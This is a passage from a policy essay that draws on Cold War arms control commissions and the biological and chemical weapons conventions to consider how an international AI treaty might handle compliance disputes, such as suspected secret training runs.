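War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a system of this kind for two rival powers. National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to produce tamper-evident records. A jointly governed technical secretariat would receive narrowly specified records or reports of chip use. Because the secretariat would hold some of the evidence before anyone made an accusation, the accused government would lose one of its best opportunities to stall.

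The incentive to join such a system is less certain. War on the Rocks points out that if a large lead in AI brought a lasting and decisive advantage, the leading country would have no reason to let its rival monitor it. A real system would also need help from other countries that host chips and cloud services. A suspicious run in one of those countries could leave the secretariat with an incomplete record, and the two powers could blame each other for it.

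Under the proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, a protocol could set up a council for key political decisions, an agency to monitor implementation and a separate adjudication mechanism for disputes. The council could try to broker a settlement, and governments might speak more frankly to it because it would not have to rule on the case if the talks failed. They would still have to accept the adjudication mechanism, which may be difficult, since the Council of Europe's negotiators dropped even optional arbitration.

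### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The actual arrangements between the United States and China are far more modest. The two countries agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, as Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. In September, around a meeting between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng, they proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok (2026) in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

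Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Their governments did announce a dialogue and an incident channel, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would cover risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026. China's State Council confirmed the plans a day later but kept to the term AI. In mid-November the two governments were still developing the channel, which would cover serious incidents involving either country's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. They also planned to share good practice in testing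 advanced models.

Neither government mentioned compliance or disputes when announcing the dialogue and the channel. The two countries have not agreed on a training limit that one could accuse the other of breaking. A government can use an incident channel to warn the other side that something has gone wrong, and it may do so willingly if the danger could spread. An accused government has less reason to volunteer an explanation, which is why the draft treaties set deadlines for answering clarification requests.

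If Washington and Beijing later agreed on a limit, they could still use the channel to ask about suspicious training runs. The officials who already handled incident alerts could pass on the questions, and the governments could add a deadline for replies. This first step would not require a council, but neither government would have a third party to turn to if it found a reply unconvincing.

Suspicion about motives would make disputes over compliance harder to settle. The former American officials in Chow's article value the AI talks partly for the insight they give Washington into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can read the same article, and may wonder whether an American question about a training run is really about compliance. Such a question would be easier to answer if the parties had agreed beforehand on what it may cover, perhaps only the number of operations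 and the chips involved.

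## The US-Soviet Standing Consultative Commission: private talks between two rivals

From 1973, American and Soviet officials met regularly in Geneva to question each other about suspected breaches of their nuclear arms agreements. Their commission had no outside chair, took no votes and could not rule on anything.

The two agreements date from May 1972 and are known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles, and an Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for those missiles. According to a government paper in the Ford Library, the United States proposed a standing forum in the second week of the talks, before the two sides had reached any agreement.

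The U.S. and Soviet governments' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1972) set up the Standing Consultative Commission that December. Each side sent a commissioner, a deputy and as many advisers as it liked. The commission had to meet at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Under the commission's regulations, the two commissioners took turns presiding, could write to each other between sessions, and could publish the proceedings only if both agreed. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the commission could not impose sanctions.

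The ABM Treaty required the commission to consider compliance questions and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". This allowed a government to ask about unusual activity without alleging a breach. Any information the other government gave in reply was voluntary.

Much of what outsiders know about the commission's early work comes from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the declassified record of a secret hearing. The witnesses included Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and his predecessor, Sidney Graybeal. Both had reason to speak well of their own work, but the record also contains a State Department report that goes through the disputes one by one.

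Buchheim told the senators that complaints took up only a small fraction of the sessions. The delegations spent most of their time on practical matters, such as how to dismantle a missile silo so that the other side could be sure it was out of use. They had done this for well over a year before the United States asked for a special session in early 1975 to raise its first complaints.

### Silos, radars and shelters

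The Interim Agreement barred both countries from starting to build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972. In 1973 the United States found that the Soviets were building silos of an unfamiliar design at several launch sites. The Soviets explained that these were hardened posts for controlling launches. The Americans kept the question open through 1975 and 1976 while they gathered more intelligence. They closed it in early 1977, after about two years of talks, because the Soviets were apparently using the silos as they had said. Neither side had to sign anything or change its conduct.

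The dispute over air-defence radars was more delicate. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing such radars "in an ABM mode", because a country might otherwise turn its anti-aircraft network into a missile shield. During 1973 and 1974 the United States saw signs that a radar from the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking ballistic missiles in flight. The Soviets denied any forbidden testing and said the treaty did not limit the use of these radars for range safety or instrumentation. This was awkward for the Americans, who had announced the same exception in April 1972. However, the tracking stopped soon after the Americans raised the matter.

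Agreeing on a rule took much longer. The Standing Consultative Commission's *Agreed Statement* on the use of air-defence radars at test ranges dates from November 1978, nearly four years after the special session. Under a further understanding by the Standing Consultative Commission (1985), a side that had operated such a radar during an interceptor missile launch had to explain the circumstances within 30 days.

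The Soviets' best complaint, and in Graybeal's view their only real one, was about shelters over the silos of America's Minuteman missiles. The Interim Agreement banned deliberate concealment from national technical means of verification, such as satellites. From 1973 the Americans covered silos under renovation with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet, several times the size of the earlier ones. They said the shelters kept the weather out. In early 1977 they cut the size by almost half, but the Soviets replied that the shelters still interfered with verification. The United States stopped using them in May 1979, at most about four years after the Soviets first complained, and the two sides agreed in the SALT II treaty to ban shelters that impede verification.

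In both the radar and shelter disputes, the accused government changed its conduct while denying that it had done anything wrong. A formal finding of violation would probably have made that harder.

The Soviets admitted one breach. They could add missile submarines beyond a certain point only by dismantling older launchers, and the commission's procedures gave them four months to do it. In early 1976 they were late dismantling 41 launchers. Before the Americans could complain, the Soviets admitted the delay, promised to finish by 1 June and agreed to send no more of the new submarines on sea trials until they had. The State Department reported that they kept both promises, although the columnist Jack Anderson wrote that the work continued until October. An intelligence official told the senators that such an admission must have needed approval from the top of the Soviet leadership. The precise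 deadline presumably encouraged the admission, since it left the Soviets little to dispute.

The commission had less basis for resolving a dispute when the text had a gap. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the negotiators had failed to agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviets rejected. The Soviets then deployed the SS-19, a missile well above the American limit. According to Graybeal, they had refused the definition because they knew how big their new missile would be. The Americans protested in early 1975, but the commission soon dropped the subject because the SALT II negotiators were already working on it. Those negotiators agreed on a definition in their 1979 treaty, which the US Senate never approved.

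Graybeal nevertheless warned against too much precision. He thought a numerical test for "ABM mode" would have encouraged the Soviets to design around it, and that looser wording made suspicious activity easier to challenge. The SALT I disputes give his view some support, since a vague rule helped the Americans question the SA-5 radar. They also give some support to the numerical caps that Scher and colleagues prefer for AI training, because the lack of a definition left the Americans with no case against the SS-19.

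The Soviets also liked to raise as many complaints as the Americans did. In early 1975 they asked about 177 Atlas and Titan launchers that the United States had retired by the end of 1966, some of which it had since sold. The Americans supplied details and photographs, and the discussion ended within months. Graybeal believed that the Soviets had never been worried about these launchers and only wanted to even the number of complaints.

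### The case for and against confidentiality

Buchheim credited much of the commission's success to privacy. In private, he said, the Soviets would tolerate being spoken to in almost any way, and the word "cheating" did come up, but they reacted badly to the same accusation in public. Graybeal added that the delegations could clear up an ambiguity before outsiders concluded that the agreements were "coming unglued".

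The Soviets cared enough about privacy to raise breaches of it as a compliance complaint. They objected after American publications speculated about the violations that delegates would discuss at the special session in 1975. They objected again in 1978, when the United States released a paper on SALT I compliance.

Two senators at the hearing saw drawbacks to keeping the talks private. Edmund Muskie said that the public would sooner believe a specific, unanswered charge than a general assurance that all was well. John Glenn doubted that a government that had just spent millions of dollars promoting SALT II would want to expose violations of it. Graybeal replied that an unanswered question would fester and undermine the agreement, so a government that valued the treaty would raise it early.

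Graybeal was describing what a sensible government would do, but outsiders had few ways to check whether their own did. Six congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached, but not the minutes of the American working group that recommended which questions to raise. Glenn therefore could not easily have found out which suspicions officials had decided to drop.

A council can keep its talks private and still publish the results. Graybeal himself thought the results deserved "a second look" after the discussions ended. The State Department did roughly this in July 1979, when it published a report setting out the complaint, the reply and the outcome for 14 questions the two sides had raised. If the department had published each result when the case closed, it might have answered Muskie's objection before the SALT II debate began.

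### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders, facing outward, because one in the interior could help guide interceptors against incoming warheads. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989), the Krasnoyarsk radar was more than 465 miles from the nearest border and faced across 2,500 miles of Soviet territory.

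The Soviets said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. The arms control scholar Michael Krepon, drawing on a book by two former Soviet experts, writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that the military wanted early warning of missiles from the north-east. A legal site such as Norilsk had harsh weather and no infrastructure for such a project, so the defence minister and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk, mainly to save money, and used space tracking as a cover story. On this account, the Soviets knowingly broke the rule about location but were not building the nationwide missile defence that the Americans feared.

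By August 1988, the Americans had been pressing the Soviets to dismantle the radar for more than five years, in the commission and through other channels, according to the U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988). Some Soviet officials privately agreed with them. In a December 1986 note published by George Washington University, Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, and noted that the Americans were disputing the space-tracking explanation. Further requests for clarification would probably not have helped, because officials in Moscow already knew the answer and their government would not give it.

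Another internal Soviet paper in the George Washington University collection considered what Moscow might get in return for the radar. As a last resort, it suggested dismantling the equipment if both countries agreed not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years. It advised keeping the other American accusations, which it called biased, out of the coming summit and leaving them to the commission.

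The Soviets made concessions slowly. They let American visitors tour the site in 1987, which the Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* interpreted as a possible way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that they also halted construction that October. According to the *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)* to Reagan, his advisers were split in July 1988 over whether to declare a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the other party suspend or end the treaty. Later that month the Soviets offered to dismantle the radar, while still denying that it broke the treaty.

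A formal review of the treaty in August ended without a settlement. The United States said that it could not conclude a new strategic arms agreement while the radar stood. In September 1989 Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, told the US secretary of state, James Baker, that Moscow would dismantle it completely. A month later he admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated the ABM treaty". He implied that the military had misled civilian leaders about it, but Katayev's note shows that the problem was known in Moscow by the end of 1986.

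The commission gave the Americans a place to put their complaint and the Soviet explanation on record, but there is little sign that it moved the Soviet position. Krepon attributes the outcome to Mikhail Gorbachev's need for a treaty reducing strategic forces, which the Americans were withholding. Ministers worked out the terms. Complying was also harder than in the disputes of the 1970s. The Soviets could stop using an SA-5 radar to track missiles while still denying that they had tested it illegally, but at Krasnoyarsk they had to demolish a building that Shevardnadze compared to an Egyptian pyramid. An AI developer could likewise pause a disputed training run with fairly little loss, but its government would fight much harder against an order to delete a finished model.

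### Whether the commission buried violations

Relations within the commission had deteriorated well before then. In April 1983, Pringle reported in *Reagan’s accusations could destroy S.A.L.T. Treaty* that the Reagan administration was leaking charges about Soviet missile tests to the press when it could have taken them to the commission in Geneva. Two years later the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, called the commission "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept".

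Halsted, a former official of the US arms control agency, blamed Weinberger himself. His *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* says Weinberger ordered the American commissioner to use the sessions only to accuse the Soviets and forbade him to explore questionable practices with them. That would have defeated most of the purpose of meeting. But Halsted exaggerated when he called the commission a joke. It produced two understandings in 1985, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’* reported, and Reagan told Congress that year that the two sides had held "extensive exchanges" there about Soviet non-compliance.

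The critics had a better argument than Weinberger's phrase suggests. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that the ambiguities in SALT I were deliberate, because they reflected Soviet interests in weapons under development or close to testing. If so, a commission that treated every dispute as a misunderstanding would help the side that had planned the loophole. The SS-19 case fits this account well, but the silo case does not, because the Americans investigated the silos for years and found that the Soviet explanation held up.

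Closing the silo case in private did not persuade the critics either. A February 1984 Senate speech, preserved in the CIA archive, still listed the silos as a violation seven years after the United States dropped the matter.

Halsted claimed that the commission had satisfactorily resolved every question in the State Department's report. This gives the commission too much credit, because the SALT II negotiators settled the definition of a heavy missile and the final ban on shelters.

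Weinberger's charge also fits Krasnoyarsk poorly, because the Americans pursued that case in public as well as in private. Some of the most useful pressure came from people who wanted to save the treaty, whom the Soviets could not easily dismiss as enemies of arms control. Robert McNamara, George Kennan and two other prominent supporters of arms control wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1984 that the radar was a violation, as *Radar Violation*, a letter in the Los Angeles Times, points out. Because the commission had no neutral member, their judgment was about the closest thing to an independent finding.

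*Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission* (Graybeal and Krepon, 1988) treated the commission as in need of repair. The commission continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. In 1997, according to the Acronym Institute, the United States and four successor states signed new regulations to include Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. Those arrangements never took effect, and the commission ended when the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

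### Later commissions and the right to stay away

By then Washington and Moscow had a second commission, the Special Verification Commission, set up under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. The treaty banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The commission was to meet whenever either side asked, to resolve compliance questions. The treaty also provided for on-site inspections, but these ended in 2001, and the commission did not meet between 2003 and 2016.

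In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile within the banned range. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia at first said it did not know which missile the Americans meant, and later said the 9M729's range complied with the treaty. The commission met in November 2016 and December 2017 without settling the dispute. The Americans had evidence from flight tests but did not want to reveal how they had obtained it, and without inspections the commission had no independent way to establish the range. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister in Moscow. American officials stayed away, arguing that nobody could judge a missile's range by looking at it. The United States left the treaty that August.

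As at Krasnoyarsk, Krepon sees a deliberate breach behind a technical cover story. He guesses that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons that Gorbachev had given up, but he acknowledges that this is speculation. If he is right, Russia wanted the missile more than the treaty, and nobody on the commission could offer it enough to give the missile up. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, Gorbachev tore down the radar because he wanted a new arms agreement.

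New START, a 2010 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, gave the two sides much better sources of information. They exchanged data, notified each other about movements of weapons, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission normally met twice a year and handled many technical questions. It had less success with Russia's complaint that the United States had converted some submarine launch tubes and bombers in ways the Americans could reverse. Russia was still raising the complaint years later.

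The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. The commission was due to discuss the problem in Cairo that November, but Russia postponed the meeting just before it was to start. In January 2023 the US government found that Russia had violated the treaty by refusing inspections and by failing to meet in the commission before the treaty's deadline. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty the following month, citing Western support for Ukraine. When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the commission had not met since October 2021.

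A commission with only two members cannot meet if either government stays away. The US-China AI dialogue has the same weakness. An AI treaty with more parties could let its council meet without the accused government, hear the accuser's evidence and record that the accused had declined to answer.

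## The Biological Weapons Convention: consultation without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons. About 185 states have joined it. Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has no inspectors or standing council. When one party formally accuses another, the parties have to assemble a temporary council. They have done so twice, in 1997 and 2022. Both times the accused governments attended and answered the accusations, but the meeting ended without establishing who was right.

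### How a suspicion becomes a meeting

Article V obliges the parties to consult one another and cooperate in solving any problem with the convention's aims or application, but it sets no procedure. The parties worked one out at their review conferences, held about every five years. The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), by the arms control researcher Jean Pascal Zanders, traces the steps. In 1980 the first conference agreed that any party could request a consultative meeting of experts, open to all parties. The conferences of 1986 and 1991 added a right to ask another party for clarification, a duty to respond and a timetable.

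The request goes to the depositaries (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia), the governments that keep the treaty's official records. They must inform the other parties immediately, hold an informal planning meeting within 30 days, and convene the formal meeting within 60 days of the request.

A single government can therefore force a meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention, which it cannot do under the Council of Europe's AI convention. This worked both times, even though the United States, a depositary, was among the accused. The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention created the duty to respond through declarations at their conferences, without amending the treaty, which does not mention clarification. An AI treaty's council could make a vague duty to consult more specific in the same way.

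If consultation fails, Article VI lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, with all the evidence it can supply. The parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The convention does not explain how the Council would investigate, and each of the five permanent members can veto an investigation.

### Sverdlovsk, the case that never got a hearing

This procedure came too late for the most serious suspicion in the convention's history. In April 1979 anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory there, which would have been evidence of an illegal weapons programme. They raised the matter with Moscow in March 1980, in the last days of the first review conference.

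That conference endorsed the idea of a consultative meeting but left the details for later, so the Americans could not invoke a timetable or ask for a hearing in an agreed form. The Soviet Union could have vetoed any investigation by the Security Council. The United States pressed the Soviet government directly, but it kept to its story about the meat, which some Western scientists found plausible. The parties finished the procedure in September 1991, three months before the Soviet Union dissolved. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. That September, the three depositaries agreed on visits to one another's sites, outside the convention's procedure.

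An earlier meeting would probably not have established the cause. The best evidence came from a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, which went to the city after the Soviet collapse and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Diplomats in Geneva could not have found this out without access to the city, but they could have made Soviet officials defend the meat story in front of other countries' doctors.

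### Cuba's insects, 1997

On 21 October 1996 an American crop-spraying plane flew over Cuba with permission, on its way to an anti-drugs programme in Colombia. On 18 December Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that damages crops, in Matanzas province. Cuba accused the United States of releasing it from the plane.

Cuba's case rested mainly on the flight path and the timing. Green Left's *US wages biological war on Cuba*, a partisan account, reports an estimate that the infestation was three or four insect generations old, which would date it to October. But the article also reports that the pest was already present in Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, so it could have reached Cuba without a plane.

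Cuba asked for an explanation in late December. The United States replied in February that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner flying below him and had used his smoke generator to mark his position. Cuba did not believe this and complained to the UN Secretary-General in April. The US State Department dismissed the charge as "deliberate disinformation". On 30 June Cuba invoked Article V.

The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) lists 81 parties that attended the meeting in Geneva that August. Ian Soutar, a British ambassador, chaired it. Six vice-chairs, from Brazil, Canada, Iran, the Netherlands, Nigeria and Russia, formed its bureau, or steering group. Some governments doubted that the convention covered insects, since it does not mention infestation. They agreed to hear the complaint without settling that point, and the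 United States accepted this.

According to The Trench, the two sides and the other delegations seem to have had only the first of the three days to argue. Cuba asked for a mechanism to investigate its suspicions. The United States objected that it had already supplied the facts, and the request went no further. Afterwards Soutar told reporters it was certain that the plane had crossed Cuba and that part of the country had suffered an infestation. He added, in a Voice of America report that FAS reproduces, that the meeting had been unable to establish a causal link between the two.

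Some delegations thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, while others thought that holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. The delegations compromised by keeping Soutar and the bureau in office until the end of the year and inviting written comments, including from technical experts. Twelve states sent comments, and the bureau met three times. On 15 December Soutar wrote to all parties that it had "not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", partly because of the technical complexity and the passage of time.

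The extension was a good idea because it gave a small group with mixed loyalties almost four months to think about a technical question that 81 delegations could not settle in three days. But the bureau had only documents to work with. The Trench points out that Cuba apparently never challenged the United States to prove that the plane's equipment could not spray insects or their eggs, and the United States never asked for an independent genetic analysis to find out where the insects came from. Engineers and entomologists could have investigated both questions, probably at little cost.

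Zanders nevertheless thinks that the meeting "functioned well as a conflict management process", because the two governments more or less agreed to disagree. Cuba did not take the case to the Security Council, though perhaps mainly because the American veto would have made a complaint there pointless. Still, Cuba dropped the matter even though it had other options, such as asking the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of biological weapons.

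### Ukraine's laboratories, 2022

The second meeting took place during Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 and said on 6 March that its forces had uncovered American-funded military biological programmes there. It brought the claim to the Security Council three times that spring. On 13 June it sent the United States a diplomatic note, which the United States considered to contain assertions but no questions. The United States replied ten days later. Russia considered the reply insubstantial, and on 29 June it requested a formal meeting.

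The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that 89 parties attended, along with Syria, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. They held a short opening session on 26 August, just inside the 60-day limit, and began substantive discussion on 5 September, with György Molnár of Hungary as chair.

In a working paper published by the United Nations (2022), Russia claimed to have over 2,000 pages of documents about research in 46 Ukrainian laboratories under American control. *Biological weapon allegations*, by the biosecurity scholar Filippa Lentzos, lists Russia's main charges. Russia said that an American patent had possible uses in biological warfare, and that Ukrainian laboratories kept germs with little relevance to the diseases common in Ukraine. It also pointed to a Turkish drone with equipment that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and argued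 that US Defense Department funding for the laboratories itself broke the convention.

The United States and Ukraine spent parts of two days rebutting these charges, and defended the funding as part of a programme to reduce biological threats and improve public health. According to The Trench, many of the supposedly secret documents in Russia's evidence had been on public websites for years, and the United States had listed the projects in its annual declarations under the convention. Russia had already objected, correctly, that the UN cannot verify such declarations.

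Much of the dispute was about the purpose of the work. The convention does not mention research, and it allows work with germs that a government can justify as peaceful. The same freezer of samples can therefore be legal or illegal depending on why a laboratory keeps it. The research restrictions in the draft AI treaties would raise the same problem.

By Lentzos's count, Russia was the only state to allege a violation. Eight others, including China, Cuba and Iran, supported its use of the procedure or said that questions remained. Forty-two states rejected the allegations, 12 took neither side, and 25 gave no written view. More than half of the convention's members did not attend the meeting, which Lentzos takes as a sign of limited interest in dealing with compliance. Cost may also have kept some away, since only the states that attend pay for the meeting.

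The parties reached no consensus, and the final report records this in one sentence. Russia would not accept that it had received satisfactory answers, while the United States and Ukraine would not accept a text that left their conduct in doubt. Zanders had noted before the meeting that its rules allowed a vote by special majority after a 48-hour delay, but the final report mentions no vote. Russia would probably have lost one heavily, but the result would only have shown the parties' opinions, because the meeting had not sent anyone to inspect a laboratory.

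The meeting left a much better record than its 1997 predecessor. It took place in private and produced no summary of the debate, but governments could publish their own papers, and more than 70 are available. Anyone who doubts the American and Ukrainian answers can read them next to the Russian questions. For the 1997 meeting, as Think Global Health complains, the official site offers little beyond a procedural report.

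### The complaint to the Security Council

Russia went to the Security Council about six weeks after the meeting. This was the first use of Article VI since the convention took effect in 1975. Russia submitted a 310-page dossier, which, according to Lentzos, contained the same information the parties had seen in Geneva. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all 15 Council members to investigate and report by 30 November.

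The resolution to set up an investigation needed nine votes to pass (Security Council Report, *Ukraine*, 2022). On 2 November it received two, from Russia and China. The United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. The three Western powers could have vetoed the resolution, but it failed for lack of votes.

The members' speeches, summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint* (2022), show that the Geneva meeting had some influence. Ireland and Norway said that Russia had failed to substantiate its claims there. Ghana cited the lack of consensus in Geneva as a reason to abstain, and wanted a compelling initial case before any investigation. China voted in favour because, in its view, Russia's questions had gone unanswered. Neither the convention nor the review conferences define a sufficient answer,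 so each government could decide for itself.

Lentzos concludes that 13 of the 15 members thought the allegations lacked evidence. The UN's record supports a slightly weaker claim, because India and the United Arab Emirates explained their abstentions on procedural grounds, and Gabon, which had called for an investigation a week earlier, did not speak.

The vote did not clear Ukraine's laboratories either. UN officials had repeatedly told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but that the UN had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate.

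### When the accuser wants an audience

Many governments thought Russia was using the consultation to justify its invasion, and Russia's conduct gave them good reason. It had long accused a public health laboratory in Georgia of similar violations, but when Georgia invited other governments to tour the site in 2018, Russia dismissed the invitation because such visits have no formal status under the convention. It also presented the Council with old evidence and proposed a commission with 28 days to finish its work. Lentzos warns that Russia could request more meetings whenever it likes, at the expense of efforts to strengthen the convention.

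The propaganda does not seem to have persuaded the delegates, since not even Russia's friends endorsed its central charge. It may have been more persuasive outside the meeting, where many people heard about the "biolabs" but will never read a working paper. News reports counted 35 states for the United States and seven for Russia, which made it look as if seven governments believed the allegations.

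An AI treaty's council would face the same problem. A government could accuse a rival of a secret training run to damage the rival's leading developer, or to excuse a run of its own. The council cannot simply turn away complaints that look like propaganda, because accused governments tend to describe complaints that way. The United States also called Cuba's accusation "disinformation", although Cuba behaved much more like a government with a real suspicion. A strict test of evidence might also have excluded the American complaint about Sverdlovsk, which was still open to serious doubt in 1980.

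It seems better to keep meetings easy to get and make the later steps harder. The council could require the accuser to submit specific factual questions, and publish them only together with the replies. A second meeting on the same subject would require new evidence. In the Security Council, Norway called it "deeply problematic" that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. To avoid this problem, the AI council could have its chair or bureau draft the mandate for any inquiry.

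None of this would help much if the accuser rejected every finding. Russia had already disputed international inspectors' conclusions about chemical attacks in Syria. Inspectors would still have been useful in Ukraine, because their report would have given undecided governments something better to judge by than two opposing presentations.

### The talks in Geneva

Soutar's 1997 letter called for an effective protocol to the convention as soon as possible. The parties were already negotiating one, but the talks stopped in 2001. At their review conference in late 2022, they created a working group, which decides by consensus, to look again at compliance and verification, along with six other subjects.

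The working group failed to finish its report in December 2025, as CBW Events (2025) reported, and added a session in February 2026. After another session in August, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But any government can still withdraw its agreement to any paragraph until all of them accept the whole text. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. Export controls also remain in dispute, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026).

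The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the group reports to a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even an agreement would not give the convention inspectors. The draft would create one body to advise on science and another to promote cooperation, and leave verification to another working group.

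The scientific advisers might help with a question like the one about the Cuban insects, if the parties let them work on individual accusations. Anything stronger is probably years away. The parties have spent much of three decades trying to add verification to a treaty that began without it, and any one of them can still block the result. Governments negotiating an AI treaty would do better to write the fact-finding powers into the original text, even if those powers first apply only to a few large data centres.

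## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a council backed by its own inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention has permanent inspectors, a network of laboratories and written deadlines for answering an accusation, all of which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. It took effect in 1997, bans the possession and use of chemical weapons, and has 193 parties. They run it through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. All the parties sit in the OPCW's Conference, and 41 at a time sit on its Executive Council, which deals with compliance from day to day. The Technical Secretariat, led by a Director-General, employs the inspectors. The Secretariat establishes the facts, and the governments decide whether a party has broken the rules.

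### From a question to an inspection

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a party that doubts another's compliance should, whenever possible, ask that party about it first. The other party then has 10 days to send enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how that information resolves it.

A party can also put its question through the Executive Council. The Council must pass it to the accused government within 24 hours, and that government again has 10 days to reply. If the asking government finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask for more, and the Council may call on the Director-General to set up a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. If doubts remain, the asking government can request a special session of the Council, which may recommend any measure it thinks appropriate. After 60 days, or sooner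 if the matter is urgent, the asking government can request a special session of the Conference. The Council must tell every party about each request, so the accused government cannot keep the question secret. A government under suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear up the doubts about it.

The accused government controls much of the evidence throughout these steps. A challenge inspection is meant to change that. Any party may demand one at any site under another party's control, without working through the earlier steps. The accused government may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border, and it cannot refuse the inspection. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons and suggest alternatives to full access, but the inspectors' report, which goes to every party, must assess how far it cooperated.

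The Council can stop an inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Stopping it takes the votes of three-quarters of all members, or 31 out of 41, and neither the accuser nor the accused may take part. Members who abstain or stay away therefore help the inspection go ahead. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, a single council member can block an inspection.

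### Why nobody has asked for one

By July 2025 no party had requested a challenge inspection or the convention's special investigation of an alleged chemical attack, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The inspectors still train for both.

The Council's power to block challenge inspections by vote is probably not why parties haven't requested them. In September 2013 the Council told the Secretariat to inspect any other site in Syria that a party identified as involved in the country's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the inspection unwarranted or consultations had settled the matter. The Council could not block these inspections. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that no party used this stronger right.

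Ralf Trapp, who advised the convention's negotiators and then spent 13 years at the Secretariat, puts more weight on politics. In *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance*, Trapp and Tang (2021) point out that requesting an inspection means openly accusing another government, and that some states call such a request a last resort. A formal case also leads towards sanctions and forces a vote in a Council that decided nearly everything by consensus for its first 15 years. In the Syrian case, Trapp thinks governments also feared that a botched first attempt would damage the procedure.

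The OPCW's explanation is that the procedure dates from a different security environment and that governments now ask for improvised missions. It has carried these out in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. But these missions mostly go where the host government has asked for help or at least agreed to it, so they are a poor substitute in the cases the negotiators designed challenge inspections for.

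An accuser may also have something to lose from an inspection. In 2017 the United States said that a sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun had come from the Shayrat air base. According to The Century Foundation, Syria and its allies kept calling for inspectors to visit the base, while Washington showed little interest. Inspectors who arrived months after the attack might well have found nothing, and Syria would have presented that as proof of innocence.

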